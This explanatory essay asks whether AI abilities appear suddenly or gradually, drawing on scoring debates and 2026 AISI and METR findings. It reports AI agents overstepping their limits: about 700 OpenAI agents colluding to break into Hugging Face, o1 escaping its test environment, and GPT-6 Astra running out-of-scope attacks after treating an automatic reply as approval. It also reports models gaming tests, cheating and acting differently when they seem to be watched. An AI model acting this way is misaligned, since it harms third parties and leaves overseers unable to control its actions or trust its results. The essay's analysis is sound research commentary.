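In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that small language models lacked and larger ones had, such as adding three-digit numbers. They called these abilities *emergent* because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the way researchers score a test can make gradual improvement look sudden. If a model has to get every digit of a sum right to earn a mark, its score can rise sharply while its accuracy on each digit improves steadily, just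 as the success rate on a 100-step job can rise sharply while reliability on each step improves steadily.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored GPT-3 models' answers to sums by how many digits were wrong, and the sudden rise in performance became smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two ways of scoring, neither of which gave credit for nearly correct answers. The paper also shows that a harsh enough score can make image-recognition networks appear to gain an ability suddenly.

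Wei answered that people often care about the all-or-nothing score. A bank that gets one digit of a payment wrong has still sent the wrong amount. This is a good defence of practical thresholds, but in making it Wei concedes that the model itself may have changed smoothly. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues replied more directly in 2024. They compared models by how well they predicted text and found that, on some tests, models did no better than chance until their predictions reached a certain quality, even when the scores gave partial credit.

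Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that some jumps come from how performance is scored, but a new mechanism can also appear quickly. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic watched small transformers learn to continue a pattern that had occurred earlier in a text. The components responsible formed within a short stretch of training, and the models' use of earlier text improved at the same time. However, continuing a pattern is much simpler than planning, and a large model may gain thousands of such components at different times, so that its overall ability improves smoothly.

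Some 2026 results raise the same question. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the head of the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3 called GPT-6 Astra's performance "a meaningful step change". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found an even sharper contrast between models. It built a simulated company network with strong defences and asked models to take control of part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

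The score went from never passing to always passing, but the test was pass or fail and required a long series of successes, so even steady improvement would have looked sudden. Time and cost are more informative. GPT-6 Astra's typical run took 42.6 hours and its successor's took 15.4, a large gain that does not show in the pass rate.

AISI also noted that the models formed hypotheses and designed experiments to test them, which it had not seen on its earlier simulated networks. Yudkowsky had singled out choosing experiments as a kind of search over consequences, so this might be a sign of the planning he expected. The test might also have prompted it, because AISI had planted no route through this network and a model had to find its own. An older model might run simpler experiments if it had to, so an older model's failure doesn't show whether it had too little of this ability or none.

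### Agents that went beyond their task

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a security test broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many had been looking for a way to pass impossible tasks that OpenAI had given them by accident.

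About 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. In their written reasoning, they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected this to be useful to the other agents, whom they were generally inclined to help. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

Someone who believes in a threshold can read this as a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI starts making plans to influence people. These agents had gone from looking for solutions to the task to looking for anything that might lead to a pass, including ways to influence the scorer. They extended their search to a company that had nothing to do with the test.

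A gradualist can point to milder cases that came first. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. In June 2026, METR (2026) could not settle on a time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended so heavily on how METR treated cheating. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. Copies of Sol were among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Passing a test is also a much narrower aim than the lasting ambitions Ruthenis expected.

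Cotra called the incident "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence. One reader suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator had become useful ways to do so. This explanation is less reassuring than it sounds, because Yudkowsky's argument depends only on a wide enough search for ways to succeed, not on an AI wanting anything beyond its task. The explanation also fits less well with the agents' willingness to risk their own results, though they may have been imitating how people behave in a team.

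AISI then tested whether models would carry out attacks that nobody had asked for, using a simulation with OpenAI's protective filters switched off. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 completed an attack on targets outside the test's scope in none of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 29.2 per cent.

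Supporters of the threshold claim can see the rise in completed attacks, from zero to 29.2 per cent of runs over three models, as a sign that something new is forming. Critics can answer that completing an attack takes ability as well as willingness. Suppose Sol and Astra both attempt an attack in 30 per cent of runs, but Sol succeeds in 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 97 per cent. They would then complete attacks in about 6 and 29 per cent of runs, despite being equally willing. AISI found that Astra also engaged in several kinds of unsanctioned activity more often than the older models. But a weaker model may give up early or never reach the later stages of an attack, so this finding doesn't fully separate willingness from ability.

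Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. But it received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. AISI warned that Astra may also have behaved differently because it had noticed signs of a simulation.

OpenAI reported the opposite trend in its own tests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two results could both be correct if Astra stays within bounds more often in ordinary work but goes further when a test gives it a reason and an opportunity to attack. Whether the newer model seems more or less goal-directed would then depend on the situations in which people test it, as MacDermott and colleagues warned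 about their own measure.

For the people running a test, an agent's ability may matter as much as its motives. If an agent tries to break out in a third of its runs and always fails, they can read the logs and correct it. An agent that tries as often but usually succeeds may reach another company's computers before anyone reads the logs.
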